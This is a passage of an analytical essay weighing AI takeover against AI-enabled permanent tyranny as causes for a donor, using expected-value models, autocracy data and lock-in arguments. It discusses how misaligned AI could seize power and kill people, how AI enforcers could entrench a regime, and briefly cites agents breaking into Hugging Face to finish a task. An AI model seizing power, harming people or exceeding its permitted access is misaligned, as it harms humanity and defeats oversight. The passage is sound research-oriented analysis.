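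Someone following Maxipok would still try to prevent a permanent global totalitarian regime, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, but would ignore changes that make the future only somewhat better or worse. In MacAskill and Assadi's example, terrorists could soon build weapons capable of killing everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but it would also permanently entrench more authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable. If an ideal future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government (99% × 100) and 95 with it (100% × 95), yet someone following Maxipok would choose the government because it removes the risk of extinction.

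The paper separates these two effects with a formula. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if people avoid it, with 0 for the world without the action and 1 for the world with it:

change in expected value = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

In the example, this is 0.01 × 100 + 1 × (−5) = −4. Maxipok includes only the first term. Caplan had a similar worry when he warned against creating a world government to deal with other catastrophes.

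Ignoring the second term would be reasonable if almost all likely futures were either nearly worthless or nearly ideal, and if no action could lead to one in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible path. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid finding out. They also consider the view that value has an upper limit that any decent future would nearly reach. But suffering probably has no such limit, so some futures could be much worse than others.

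They then give two general arguments against Dichotomy. One is that different groups may divide the future's resources. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of survival, after which a group that uses resources as well as possible will control 40% of space, while everyone else produces nothing of value. The expected value is 80% × 40 = 32. Raising the group's share to 41% increases this to 32.8, and so does cutting the risk of extinction from 20% to 18%.

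MacAskill and Assadi also argue that people should be uncertain about Dichotomy itself. Suppose someone thinks it has a 50% chance of being true, and that otherwise the future is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 100. She should then think there is a 40% chance that the future's value will be between 10 and 90. This wouldn't matter much if the stakes were vastly higher whenever Dichotomy was true. They answer that anyone who reasons this way would have to give even more weight to stranger theories with even higher stakes, and so on without end.

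Readers of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper on the EA Forum, raised several objections. One suggested that most permanent changes for the worse would leave less than 10% of the possible value, and so would count as existential catastrophes anyway. If so, Maxipok would still usually be a useful guide. Another thought that dividing space among a vast number of groups could support Dichotomy, because good and bad societies would average out and survival would be the main thing we could still influence. This argument works if the groups' values are independent. If they all inherited their values from the same few AI systems, changing those systems could still move the average.

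A third reader thought rival governments could agree not to destroy the world much more easily than agree on which values to make permanent. Some of MacAskill and Assadi's proposals avoid this problem by delaying the decision. For instance, treaties could expire unless countries renewed them, and governments could temporarily ban anyone from claiming resources in space. The ban would slow the space settlement that Greaves and Tarsney consider promising.

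MacAskill and Assadi also suggest that advanced AI could make institutions last by enforcing a constitution indefinitely, and that groups that settled different star systems might be able to defend them forever. Their paper puts the chance of a lock-in this century at least as high as the chance of extinction. The objection that the effects of everything short of extinction eventually fade would also remove much of the case for AI safety, since AI systems that replaced humanity would continue a civilisation that humans started. So the donor can't use it to dismiss work on institutions and still put AI takeover first.

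If the donor accepts the paper's argument, she has many more causes to consider. MacAskill and Assadi want people to work on "grand challenges", events around which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Clare estimates the risk of stable totalitarianism at 0.3%, so it would probably qualify if people could prevent most of that risk. The rights of digital beings, the rules for dividing up space and the survival of democracy in the most powerful countries might also qualify, but asteroids would not. The threshold measures how much depends on an event, so the donor would still need to ask how much difference $10 million could make.

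### What 80,000 Hours now recommends

In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), 80,000 Hours announced its switch from stable totalitarianism to power grabs and moved nuclear weapons under the heading of great power conflict. It wrote that power grabs might deserve even more attention than AI takeover because so few people work on them, but might also prove less pressing than it thought. By autumn 2026, it had divided the main problems on its website into two groups.

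| Core problems | Emerging priorities |
|---|---|
| Loss of control (AI takeover) | Moral status of digital minds |
| Extreme power concentration | Gradual disempowerment |
| Engineered pandemics | S-risks (suffering on an enormous scale) |
| Great power conflict | AI-enhanced decision making |
| Factory farming | Space governance |
| Global health | Catastrophic AI misuse |
| Climate change | |

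80,000 Hours considers the emerging priorities more speculative, but thinks they could become critical as AI develops. One of these is gradual disempowerment, in which competition pushes people to hand over control to AI a little at a time. Several resemble MacAskill and Assadi's grand challenges, but this isn't independent support for their paper, because Forethought published it and also advises 80,000 Hours.

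Economic growth, patient philanthropy and the general promotion of democracy are missing from both columns. Their absence gives the donor little evidence against them, because 80,000 Hours has not investigated problems unrelated to the effects of advanced AI since April 2025. It also says it is "pretty sure" its exact ordering is wrong in some ways.

Work on preventing engineered pandemics receives more funding than the newer causes. 80,000 Hours estimates this funding at $1–2 billion a year, at least 250 times the $4 million public grant round for AI-enabled power concentration. An extra $1 million would therefore increase spending on pandemics by at most 0.1%. According to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, but only tens of people work on many other risks.

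Pandemic prevention has an advantage for donors who are unsure how much the far future should count, because it may be a priority even if only people alive today matter. 80,000 Hours thinks that someone who held that view and expected transformative AI by 2030 might still put AI and biological risks first.

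## How long each outcome would last

A pandemic that killed everyone would end human history, whereas every totalitarian regime so far has either fallen or is less than a century old. People who rank tyranny below other dangers often rely on this difference. If a dictatorship would eventually fall anyway, preventing it greatly helps the people who would have lived under it but may barely affect people living ten thousand years later.

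The general worry is that the effects of nearly everything short of extinction fade over time. Christian Tarsney distinguishes two possibilities in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Perhaps nobody can make a lasting difference, because institutions drift back to what they were or the same change would have happened anyway. Or some actions today might matter for millennia, but nobody can tell which ones.

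Tarsney thinks ignorance is the more serious obstacle. He imagines that someone who knew the odds of every outcome could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders, with enough startling, accurate predictions to convince them to follow it. Real people know far less. In Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting, experts' predictions five years ahead were still better than chance, but their accuracy had fallen towards it. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts that look more than a century ahead.

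The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes the objection further in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*. He argues that people cannot justifiably expect anything they do now to have a non-negligible good effect more than a billion years away. The donor could accept this and still care about her choice, because an effect that lasted a million years would be enough to make one danger more important than another.

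### A simple model

Suppose a state of the world has the same small chance, *r*, of ending in any given year. On average it lasts 1/*r* years. If an action changes the probability of entering that state, its value is

change in probability × yearly value at stake × 1/*r*

By Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, the donor's $10 million lowers the risk of an AI-driven catastrophe by 1 in 10 million. The table's last column shows how much expected time in the bad state she would prevent.

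| Chance of ending each year | Average duration | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Expected time prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | About 1 in 22,000 | 5 minutes |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 37% | 53 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 1 million years | 99.9% | 37 days |

Five minutes is significant because it applies to the entire world. The bottom row is worth 10,000 times as much as the top one, so duration could easily matter more than probability. A 5% chance of AI takeover is 16 times Clare's estimate for stable totalitarianism, which was 0.3125% before rounding. If a takeover would last a million years and a tyranny only a thousand, the difference in duration would favour preventing takeover by a further factor of 1,000.

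Using Clare's figure when multiplying these two factors would be a mistake, though. His 0.3% is the chance that a regime succeeds in entrenching itself, so it already allows for most regimes falling. Applying a high yearly rate to it would count the chance of collapse twice. The rate should be applied to broader estimates, such as the chance that a small group seizes power for any length of time.

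Preventing a bad state has a lasting effect only if the alternative also lasts. Tarsney calls this condition complement persistence. Stopping a coup achieves little if another one soon succeeds. The relevant *r* is the sum of two rates: the chance each year that the tyranny would have fallen, and the chance each year that a free society turns into a tyranny anyway. If those are 0.1% and 0.4%, the effect of stopping the coup lasts 200 years on average rather than 1,000.

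### Tarsney's result

Tarsney uses a model of this kind to compare two ways of spending $1 million. One is public health work in poor countries, which would add about 10,000 years of healthy life in total. The other is reducing existential risk, for which he counts only the benefits that begin a thousand years from now.

He chooses an assumption unfavorable to longtermism, which is that if everyone on Earth spent all their working hours for the next thousand years on survival, humanity's chance of surviving that long would rise by one percentage point. That effort would total 10 quadrillion hours. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours, so it would raise the chance by 1 in 50 trillion.

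If humanity stays on Earth and future people are about as numerous and well off as today's, each year contains 6 billion years of healthy life. Multiplying that by 1 in 50 trillion gives 0.00012 healthy years for each year the effect lasts. The effect would have to last more than 80 million years to match public health, so *r* would have to be below about 1.2 in 100 million. Tarsney calls this threshold extremely demanding.

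Space settlement changes the answer. He assumes that settlers spread in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people per star. The number of stars they reach grows roughly with the cube of time, so most of the value comes late and depends on the effect lasting until then. The table gives the good done by existential risk reduction as a multiple of the good done by public health.

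| Chance each year that the effect ends | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles space |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.1% | 0.000012 | 0.0003 |
| 0.01% | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million |

If humanity settles space, reducing existential risk does more good if *r* is below 0.0135% a year, or about one ending every 7,400 years. Tarsney thinks the true rate may well be that low, but says this is far from obvious.

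The Earth-only result also depends heavily on his pessimistic inputs. If $1 million lowered the risk by 1 in 10 billion, and the solar system eventually supported 100 times as much welfare as today, existential risk reduction would be the better choice as long as *r* stayed below about 0.6% a year, which corresponds to an effect that lasts 170 years on average.

Nobody knows *r*, so Tarsney also does the calculation with uncertainty about its value. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity settles space and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance that *r* is one in a million or lower. Those chances alone make existential risk reduction about 47 times as good as public health. He concludes that the case for longtermism holds if people simply maximise expected value. But it may then depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, and he thinks there are reasonable grounds to worry about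 that.

His most relevant conclusion for the donor is that reducing existential risk may do more good than reforming institutions or changing values, because people can undo a reform, or achieve it later if it fails now. This is a good argument against many kinds of political work, but it supports preventing AI takeover less clearly, because his calculations depend on whether any intelligent civilisation exists. AI systems that replaced humanity and settled the stars would presumably count as one. The conclusion applies most directly to dangers such as engineered pandemics, which could leave nobody behind.

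### How long autocracies have lasted

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, provides data on how long ordinary autocracies last, covering 280 regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. The data contain 4,587 observations, each covering one country in one year. If all of those were years of autocratic rule, the average regime appears in the data for about 16 years, and at most about 6% of regimes ended per year on average. The true average lifespan is longer, since some regimes began before 1946 and others were still in power in 2010.

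How long an autocracy lasts depends on whether one counts the time in power of the leader, the regime or any autocratic government in the country. Only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. More than half of the regimes that collapsed gave way to another autocracy. After extremists assassinated Anwar Sadat in Egypt, Hosni Mubarak, who came from the same inner circle, replaced him and the regime continued. The Shah of Iran's fall in 1979 ended his regime, but clerics set up a new autocracy. Iran has been an autocracy for its entire independent history, under two regimes with little in common.

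If autocratic regimes end at a rate of 6% a year, they last about 17 years on average. If half of them are replaced by new autocracies, autocracy itself ends at 3% a year and lasts about 33 years. The 33-year figure is the relevant one for people's freedom, but the 17-year figure is more relevant to the risk of a single ideology shaping the whole future, because a new regime often abandons the old one's aims.

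Geddes and colleagues also record how each regime lost power, for instance through a coup, an uprising or a lost election. Their preliminary evidence suggests that democracy is less likely to follow when the dictator had wide personal control over policy, when opponents forced the regime out, or when it ended in violence. Geddes, Wright and Frantz later found, in *Why Dictatorships Fall* (2018), that military-led regimes don't last as long as civilian ones, and that a dictator's death is especially likely to cause a crisis if he had concentrated great power in his own hands.

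An autocracy with a 3% chance of ending each year would have about a 1 in 10 trillion chance of lasting a thousand years. The donor could ignore permanent tyranny if this historical rate applied to a world with advanced AI, but there are three reasons not to apply it.

None of these rulers had AI that could weaken the forces that ended their regimes, or an AI successor to take over when they died.

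An average is also a poor guide to a rare, very durable regime. Suppose there is a 99% chance that a new dictatorship lasts 33 years and a 1% chance that AI makes it last a million. Its expected duration is about 10,000 years, and almost all of that comes from the 1% chance. Data on past regimes can't show whether 1% is too high, because none of them had advanced AI.

Finally, a dictator doesn't need to stay in power for long if he is in power at the right time. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a ruler who first secures ten years in office and uses them to find ways of holding on for twenty more. During those twenty years, somebody develops AI that can do everything people can, and the ruler, whose regime would have looked ordinary until then, uses it to entrench himself for good.

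AI could also raise the rate at which governments fall. New technology has often upset the balance of power, and a period of very fast progress might bring down several governments in a decade. A ruler would have to stay in power through that period to benefit from any stability that followed.

### How AI could hold a regime in place

A constitution lasts only as long as people keep enforcing it. A dictator can write down his wishes, but later officials have to interpret them, and those officials want things for themselves. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence would solve both problems. By this they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. Their argument doesn't require superintelligence. It has four steps:

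1. The regime stores its goals in a digital mind as well as in a text. An AI system or an emulation of the dictator's brain could give judgments on situations that nobody foresaw. Digital error correction would keep the stored copy accurate for millions or even billions of years, and backups in many places would protect it from local accidents.
2. AI systems do every job on which the regime depends. Engineers could design them to pursue the regime's goals more single-mindedly than human officials do, and test them in simulated emergencies before giving them any power.
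3. The regime watches for changes in their goals. It could keep resetting the systems to a well-tested state, or start up an original copy to decide a difficult case. It could also let many copies judge the case separately and take a vote, so that random changes cancel out.
4. The regime removes outside threats. It could survive a dust cloud that blocked the sun for a few years by using other sources of energy. Its loyal AI systems would far outnumber everyone else, and could stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power or leaving to settle space on their own.

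Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that such an institution could last for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. In the simple model, that would put *r* at one in a million or far lower.

They mainly claim that this is feasible and say little about how likely it is. They accept that almost nobody may want to create an institution whose goals they could never change afterwards, but a ruler who already has enough control could create one without anyone else's agreement.

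Several conditions have to hold:

- AI can replace people in every essential job.
- Engineers can reliably give AI systems the goals they choose.
- Those goals stay the same while the systems go on learning.
- The regime has uncontested military and economic dominance, at least for a while.
- Whoever is in charge wants to make the arrangement permanent.

If engineers can't control the goals of AI systems, the dictator's plan fails, but people don't necessarily become free. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that if developers keep building more capable systems without solving this problem, misaligned AI will likely end up in charge.

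Keeping goals fixed may be harder than storing them. People's values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if AI systems work the same way, new experiences could change their goals. Having copies of a system vote wouldn't correct a fault that all of them shared. A very cautious regime could forbid philosophy, or even stop scientific progress, so that its systems never encountered a situation their original goals didn't cover. That would make it less able to deal with unforeseen threats. If it stopped progress too early, it might never leave Earth, which the expanding Sun will make uninhabitable within a few billion years.

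A regime that controlled only part of the world would have to keep advancing, or its rivals would overtake it. It might become safe if it settled other star systems. MacAskill and Assadi think defenders there could have a large advantage, since attackers would have to hit targets light years away. Defenders could also surround themselves with dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. The same advantages would protect free societies, so each side might keep its share of space indefinitely, unless it met a stronger alien civilisation.

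Suppose a regime faces one serious challenge each century. It would have to survive nine out of ten challenges to last a thousand years on average, and 9,999 out of 10,000 to last a million. A thousand years seems quite believable for a regime with loyal AI soldiers. Lasting a million years would require more reliability than any institution has ever shown, unless the regime became so dominant that it no longer faced serious challenges.

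An AI takeover would last for much the same reasons. It has a modest advantage in durability because misaligned systems' rule doesn't depend on their obeying anyone. If their goals changed after a thousand years, people would still not be back in control. The advantage is only modest because the same could be true of a dictator's AI enforcers. If perfect copying of software would make a takeover permanent, it should also make an AI-enforced tyranny last a very long time. The historical rates remain a fair guide to a tyranny that never gets such AI.

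### Preventing extinction can wash out too

Saving humanity this decade does little for the far future if something else destroys it in the next century. Many longtermists assume that we live in a "time of perils", an unusually dangerous period after which the risk will fall. David Thorstad, whom Tarsney cites, has argued against this hypothesis.

The simple model shows how much depends on it. Suppose the donor could remove 1% of this century's extinction risk.

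| Risk this century | Risk afterwards | Average future if humanity survives the century | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Stays at about 0.2% a year | 500 years | 1 year |
| 1% | Stays at about 0.01% a year | 10,000 years | 1 year |
| 20% | Falls to 1 in a million a year | 1 million years | 2,000 years |
| 1% | Falls to 1 in a million a year | 1 million years | 100 years |

If the risk never falls, the gain is one year however large the risk is. A higher risk gives the donor more to remove, but it shortens the future she is saving by the same factor. Believing that the world is very dangerous therefore makes preventing extinction a top priority for the far future only if she also believes that the danger will pass.

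People who expect the danger to pass often point to space settlement, since no single disaster would then reach everyone. Tarsney finds this plausible but speculative. Living on several planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these are probably minor risks compared with AI, engineered viruses and nuclear war. A hundred years ago, hardly anyone could have imagined today's worst dangers, so later technology may bring new ones. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity a 50% chance of surviving the century, which amounts to an extinction risk of about 0.7% a year. If that risk stayed constant, humanity would last about 145 years on average.

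Human extinction may not permanently rid this part of space of intelligent life, since another intelligent species could evolve on Earth or aliens could eventually settle here. Tarsney thinks it is safe to assume that such replacements arrive no more than once per million years on average, but plausible estimates of how often intelligent civilisations arise in the universe span more than 200 orders of magnitude. Greaves and MacAskill considered it very unlikely that humanity would evolve again, but MacAskill has since written that another technologically capable species would probably appear if a pandemic killed everyone.

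Totalitarian lock-in could be more permanent than human extinction, contrary to the usual view. If humans died out, a successor species could emerge, perhaps within a few million years. An AI-run regime might last a billion years, and it would have every reason to stop a successor from emerging.

The long-term case for work against tyranny depends on its own version of the time of perils, in which the risk is high now but later falls for good. If AI makes it easy for someone to seize power in every generation, defeating this generation's plotters achieves little for the far future. The work has lasting value if free societies can use the time it gives them to make later attempts much harder, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with a coup. The case for AI safety also depends on a lasting fall in risk, since each new generation of AI could bring another chance of takeover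 unless researchers find methods that keep working as the systems become more capable.

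## How bad each outcome would be

Even if an AI takeover and a tyranny were equally likely and equally permanent, a donor would have reason to focus on whichever would make the future worse.

Put the whole future on a scale where human extinction scores 0 and a good future scores 1. A future that scores below 0 contains so much suffering that it would be better if nobody existed. The expected loss from a danger is then

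probability × (1 − value)

This example uses invented numbers and assumes that both outcomes are permanent.

| Outcome | Probability | Value of the resulting future | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 5% | 0 | 0.05 |
| Tyranny that keeps some of what matters | 2% | 0.3 | 0.014 |
| Tyranny worse than extinction | 2% | −1 | 0.04 |

Takeover is the bigger loss in both comparisons, but it is only 1.25 times as large when the tyranny is worse than extinction, down from 3.6 times. The tyranny would be the bigger loss if it scored below −1.5, or if it scored −1 and a future run by misaligned AI scored above 0.2. With Clare's revised estimate of 0.3125% instead of 2%, the tyranny would have to score −15 to match takeover. With his original estimate of 1 in 30,000, it would have to score about −1,500.

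### Whether a takeover would kill everyone

Takeover scores 0 in the example. MacAskill expects people to survive most takeovers and AI to settle space either way, so for him the main question is who guides the future, and the 0 seems less obvious than it would if takeover meant extinction. He gives an under 1% chance that something happens by 2100 to stop Earth-originating life, including AI, from ever reaching the stars, and a more than 50% chance that something happens by then to meaningfully change how good Earth-originating civilisation is in the long run. He accepts that people can't predict many of these changes, but doesn't think this makes up for the difference between the two probabilities.

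He thinks a few AI systems with a slight reason to keep some people alive would be enough for those people to survive, because it would take so few resources. The systems might care a little about people, feel something like nostalgia, or want to keep a promise to humans who had helped them. They might also want people for experiments, in which case surviving might not be good for the people kept alive.

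Others think an AI takeover would probably kill everyone. *But why would the AI kill us?*, an online discussion, includes the argument that an AI would want to stop people from building a rival AI and would have little reason to leave clever opponents alive. One commenter thought billions of deaths were reasonably likely, but put the chance nearer 50% than 99%.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from an organisation that works on AI safety, gives a more detailed estimate. If misaligned AI takes over, it puts the chance of human extinction at about 25% and expects about half of the people then alive to die. The extinction estimate has three parts:

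- **Industrial growth (15%).** AI systems might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials, and people would die as a side effect.
- **The struggle for power (5%).** Killing people could make a takeover more likely to succeed, especially if the AI wasn't powerful enough to be sure of winning otherwise.
- **A wish to kill people (4%).** Training might give an AI strange preferences about humans, including a preference for changing them so much that it amounts to killing them.

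The first part depends on the kind of slight motive MacAskill describes. Redwood Research estimates that sparing humanity would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. It gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to spare humanity despite this, and a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, because the AI might be impatient, might be competing with other AI systems that wouldn't wait, or might never act on something so unimportant to it. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. The survivors might still end up in a shelter on a ruined planet.

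A reader of the notes accepted this reasoning but put the chance that an AI would care even a little about people at no more than 10–15%. The reader argued that developers could make an AI care about people in the right way only if alignment went very well, in which case the AI wouldn't have taken over. If some trace of concern for humans survived training, the reader thought the AI would probably satisfy it with crude simulated humans who praised its work. This is a good reason to doubt that a misaligned AI would treat people as they want to be treated. It is less convincing as an argument that humans would go extinct, because an AI could keep people alive for reasons other than the kind of concern its makers wanted it to have.

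Whether an AI takeover would kill everyone matters a lot to people alive today, but much less to the value of the far future. If the survivors received a billionth of all resources, and the future's value were proportional to the resources used well, their survival would add only a billionth of the value possible. Almost all the rest would depend on what the AI did with the other resources. Redwood Research similarly thinks that changing the estimated chance of extinction from 10% to 90% probably shouldn't change people's priorities much, since a takeover would probably make the future much worse either way.

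### Rule by misaligned AI or by a few people

A selfish human ruler probably still enjoys friendship, love and games, and might fill at least some of the future with them, whereas a misaligned AI might fill it with something nobody would value. This is the simplest reason to give human rule a higher score.

Hadshar gives three more reasons a future run by a few people could turn out all right. AI might create enough wealth for people without power to live better than the richest do now, if the rulers allowed it. Dictators censor and torture people partly to stay in power, so a dictator who could never lose power would have less need to do either. And a decent person might take control reluctantly, to stop others from racing to build unsafe AI.

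She doesn't find these arguments very convincing. Even a kind ruler might do a lot of damage by never questioning his own values. The Romans and the Victorians had moral blind spots that later generations could correct, but nobody could correct a permanent ruler's. Fewer values and ways of life would survive, and most people would have no say in decisions about their own lives. Anyone who values justice for its own sake will count this as a loss even if everybody is rich. A comfortable oligarchy could therefore score well below 1, though no evidence shows whether it should get 0.3 or 0.8.

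Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards the opposite ranking, though he presents the piece as a rough research note and doesn't have much confidence in it.

Davidson first compares the average person with the average AI system. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish or cruel, and life still often does. AI developers try to reward only good behaviour, and they can watch a system far more closely than society can watch a person. He thinks this has already made AI models more patient, honest and selfless than people.

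But an AI system that would seize power isn't an average one. Suppose nine out of ten AI systems would create a future worth 0.9 and the tenth would create one worth 0. Suppose also that half of all people would create a future worth 0.6 and the other half one worth 0.3. The average AI future is then worth 0.81, and the average human future 0.45. But if only the worse kind of AI and the worse kind of person seize power, the AI future is worth 0 and the human future 0.3.

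Davidson thinks a takeover would be only moderate evidence that the AI's values are bad, because whether an AI seizes power depends mainly on how willing it is to cooperate and respect the law, and less on what it wants in the long run. Training might fail to make it cooperative but still give it fairly good aims. He is more worried about the kind of person who would take over, because people willing to seize power for themselves are more likely to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. They may also want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which he considers less likely in an AI. He also thinks an AI able to take over would be too competent to make certain enormous mistakes, though a human ruler could avoid them by taking an AI's advice.

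His main doubt is that future systems may spend most of their training on automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward them for results. A system trained this way might seize power and then waste much of the future on efficient, pointless work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face to solve a problem look more like such a system than like a patient and honest assistant. Developers could also train these systems in virtual companies, among colleagues and customers, and reward them for treating others well. Funding research on this would give the donor a way to make a takeover less harmful as well as less likely.

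In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter recalled that several people there had previously concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation than AI takeover. The question had also been a common topic at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent extreme suffering. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), however, argues that plausibly no human can be trusted with the power that fully aligned AI would provide. People who have thought carefully about this still disagree, so the donor shouldn't assume a human ruler is the safer choice.

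Davidson's view could change the ranking in the opening example. If a future run by misaligned AI scored 0.3, the expected loss from takeover would fall to 0.035. This is still more than twice the loss from the milder tyranny, but slightly less than the loss from the tyranny that scores −1.

### Malevolence and fanaticism

An outcome could score −1 if a ruler wanted people to suffer. Even selfish rulers rarely want this for its own sake, but Althaus worries about sadists, who enjoy causing pain, and fanatics who think their enemies deserve it. With advanced AI, either could deliberately cause suffering on a scale no earlier tyrant could reach.

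*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* makes this case at length. It defines fanatics by their absolute certainty, their division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and their willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. By its count, fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and fanatical actors were responsible for 69% of deaths from mass violence in that period. These figures depend on debatable judgments about how to classify each event, but the pattern would probably hold if a few events were classified differently.

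A fanatic may be willing to die for a cause, whereas a malevolent person, someone with strong psychopathic or sadistic traits, usually acts for himself. Many of the worst leaders, including Hitler, Stalin and Mao, seem to have been both fanatical and malevolent.

The greatest worry in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* is the belief that wrongdoers deserve endless punishment. Its survey recruited 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the answers of the 1,084 who met its inclusion criteria. It looked for people who gave three answers:

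- They agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever.
- When asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, they chose "forever".
- They said that at least 1% of humanity deserved this.

In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% gave all three answers. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19–25% did.

These results are disturbing, but they are weak evidence about what anyone would do. Many participants contradicted themselves, the online samples didn't represent their countries, and agreeing with a strange hypothetical has no consequences. Most religious believers would also regard building a hell as blasphemy, since they think only God may judge the dead. The survey does suggest that more than a tiny number of people wish for eternal punishment, and in a permanent dictatorship a single ruler who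 shared that wish could act on it.

The worst futures could come from AI that does exactly what a fanatic wants. Fanatics often want to be proved right more than they want the truth, so the hope that superintelligent advisers would correct a ruler's false beliefs may be misplaced. Yigal Amir, who assassinated Israel's prime minister in 1995, apparently acted partly to make a religious prediction come true. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a hypothetical leader of a theocracy who controls a superintelligent AI in 2040. An AI that served his wishes might avoid telling him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities, and instead change the world to match his beliefs.

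Fanatics start from a weak position, though. The three authoritarian states most clearly governed by fanatical ideologies, Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, produce about 0.5% of world GDP, while liberal democracies produce roughly 75%. Fanatics also find it hard to keep allies, and they reject useful evidence. Nazi Germany's nuclear programme failed partly because the regime dismissed relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". But fanatics are more willing than most people to attempt a violent coup, and they have often succeeded. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, fanaticism is more likely to die out than to take over the world, but fanatics could also keep a small part of the universe permanently.

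A totalitarian regime could matter even if it controlled only a small part of the future's resources. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) counts a technology that might let such a regime permanently seize 1% of all resources among the major challenges AI could bring. If the other 99% went to a good civilisation, and the regime's share were as bad as an equal share of that civilisation was good, the whole future would score 0.98, on a scale where 1 means the good civilisation has everything. If the regime's share were 100 times as bad, the future would score −0.01, because the harm would outweigh all the good elsewhere.

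A small chance of a very bad ruler can have the same effect on the average. Suppose 95% of the people who might seize the world would leave a future worth 0.4, and the other 5% would leave one worth −10. The average is 0.95 × 0.4 − 0.05 × 10 = −0.12, which is worse than extinction, even though nearly all of these rulers would leave something of value. The donor's score for tyranny therefore depends largely on a few extreme cases, which are the ones she has the least evidence about.

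AI takeover could also score below 0. Redwood Research thinks an AI that picked up odd goals about humans during training might create a universe somewhat worse than an empty one, though probably much less bad than one designed to maximise suffering. If so, the possibility of deliberate cruelty lowers the score for human rule more than for AI rule.

### How moral views change the ranking

So far, an empty future has counted as a loss because it lacks the happy people who could have lived in it. Some philosophers reject this. On what Thornley calls a person-affecting approach, people should care about making lives good, but not about creating new people who would have good lives. On this view, people who are never born because of an extinction don't miss out on anything.

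Greaves and MacAskill think the case for longtermism holds even on this view, because people can also improve a future in which somebody will live anyway. Preventing a permanent tyranny would do that, but preventing extinction would lose most of its long-run value because it changes whether future people exist at all.

Preventing extinction would still save people who are alive now. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures imply that spending $10 million on AI safety would lower the probability of a takeover by 1 in 10 million. If a takeover killed half of the world's 8 billion people, that would save 400 lives in expectation, compared with about 2,500 if the money went to bednets. But Greaves and MacAskill assume only a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. If the chance of takeover is 5% and the money removes the same share of it, the expected number of lives saved rises to 20,000. A donor could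 therefore put AI safety ahead of bednets even if she didn't care about future people at all.

Stricter person-affecting views also weaken the case for preventing tyranny. On these views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for some particular person. A tyranny would change who met whom and which children they had, so after several generations almost nobody living under it would have existed in a free society. Its later victims would not have had better lives without it, so on these views it is not worse for them. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, lists work on whether longtermism holds on person-affecting views and on views that give harms more weight than benefits.

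Suffering-focused views hold that preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness. The table shows the effect if the milder tyranny's score of 0.3 is made up of 0.5 for happiness minus 0.2 for suffering, a good future contains no suffering, and an AI takeover leaves no conscious beings. It keeps the probabilities of 5% and 2% and leaves out people alive today.

| What counts | Expected loss from takeover | Expected loss from tyranny |
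|---|---|---|
| Happiness and suffering equally | 0.05 | 0.014 |
| Suffering ten times as much as happiness | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Only the lives of people who will exist anyway | 0 | 0.014 |
| Only suffering | 0 | 0.004 |

The facts about the tyranny are the same in every row. Counting suffering ten times as much lowers the tyranny's score from 0.3 to −1.5, which makes the two dangers equal. In the last two rows, only one of the two dangers, tyranny, matters for the far future. Thornley notes that someone who expects humanity's survival to be bad on balance might see early extinction as the lesser evil.

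A donor who cares only about suffering could still put AI alignment first, because the zeros for takeover hold only if it leaves no conscious beings. Misaligned systems might create vast numbers of digital minds that could suffer, for instance by using them as workers or torturing them to carry out a threat. If the AI's future contained half as much suffering as the tyranny, the expected loss from takeover in the last row would be 5% × 0.1 = 0.005, slightly more than the 0.004 from tyranny. This donor would have more reason to fund research that makes AI systems less prone to threats, revenge and escalating conflict than work that only prevents extinction.

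## Whether the two are separate problems

Much of the work the donor could fund affects both AI takeover and tyranny, though so far she has treated them as two causes, each with its own probability, harm and budget. Clare writes in his 80,000 Hours profile that most, and possibly all, plausible routes to stable totalitarianism use advanced AI, so he recommends AI governance as a way to prevent tyranny. Greaves and MacAskill, who treat the two AI risks together, recommend policy work as a way to make AI safe.

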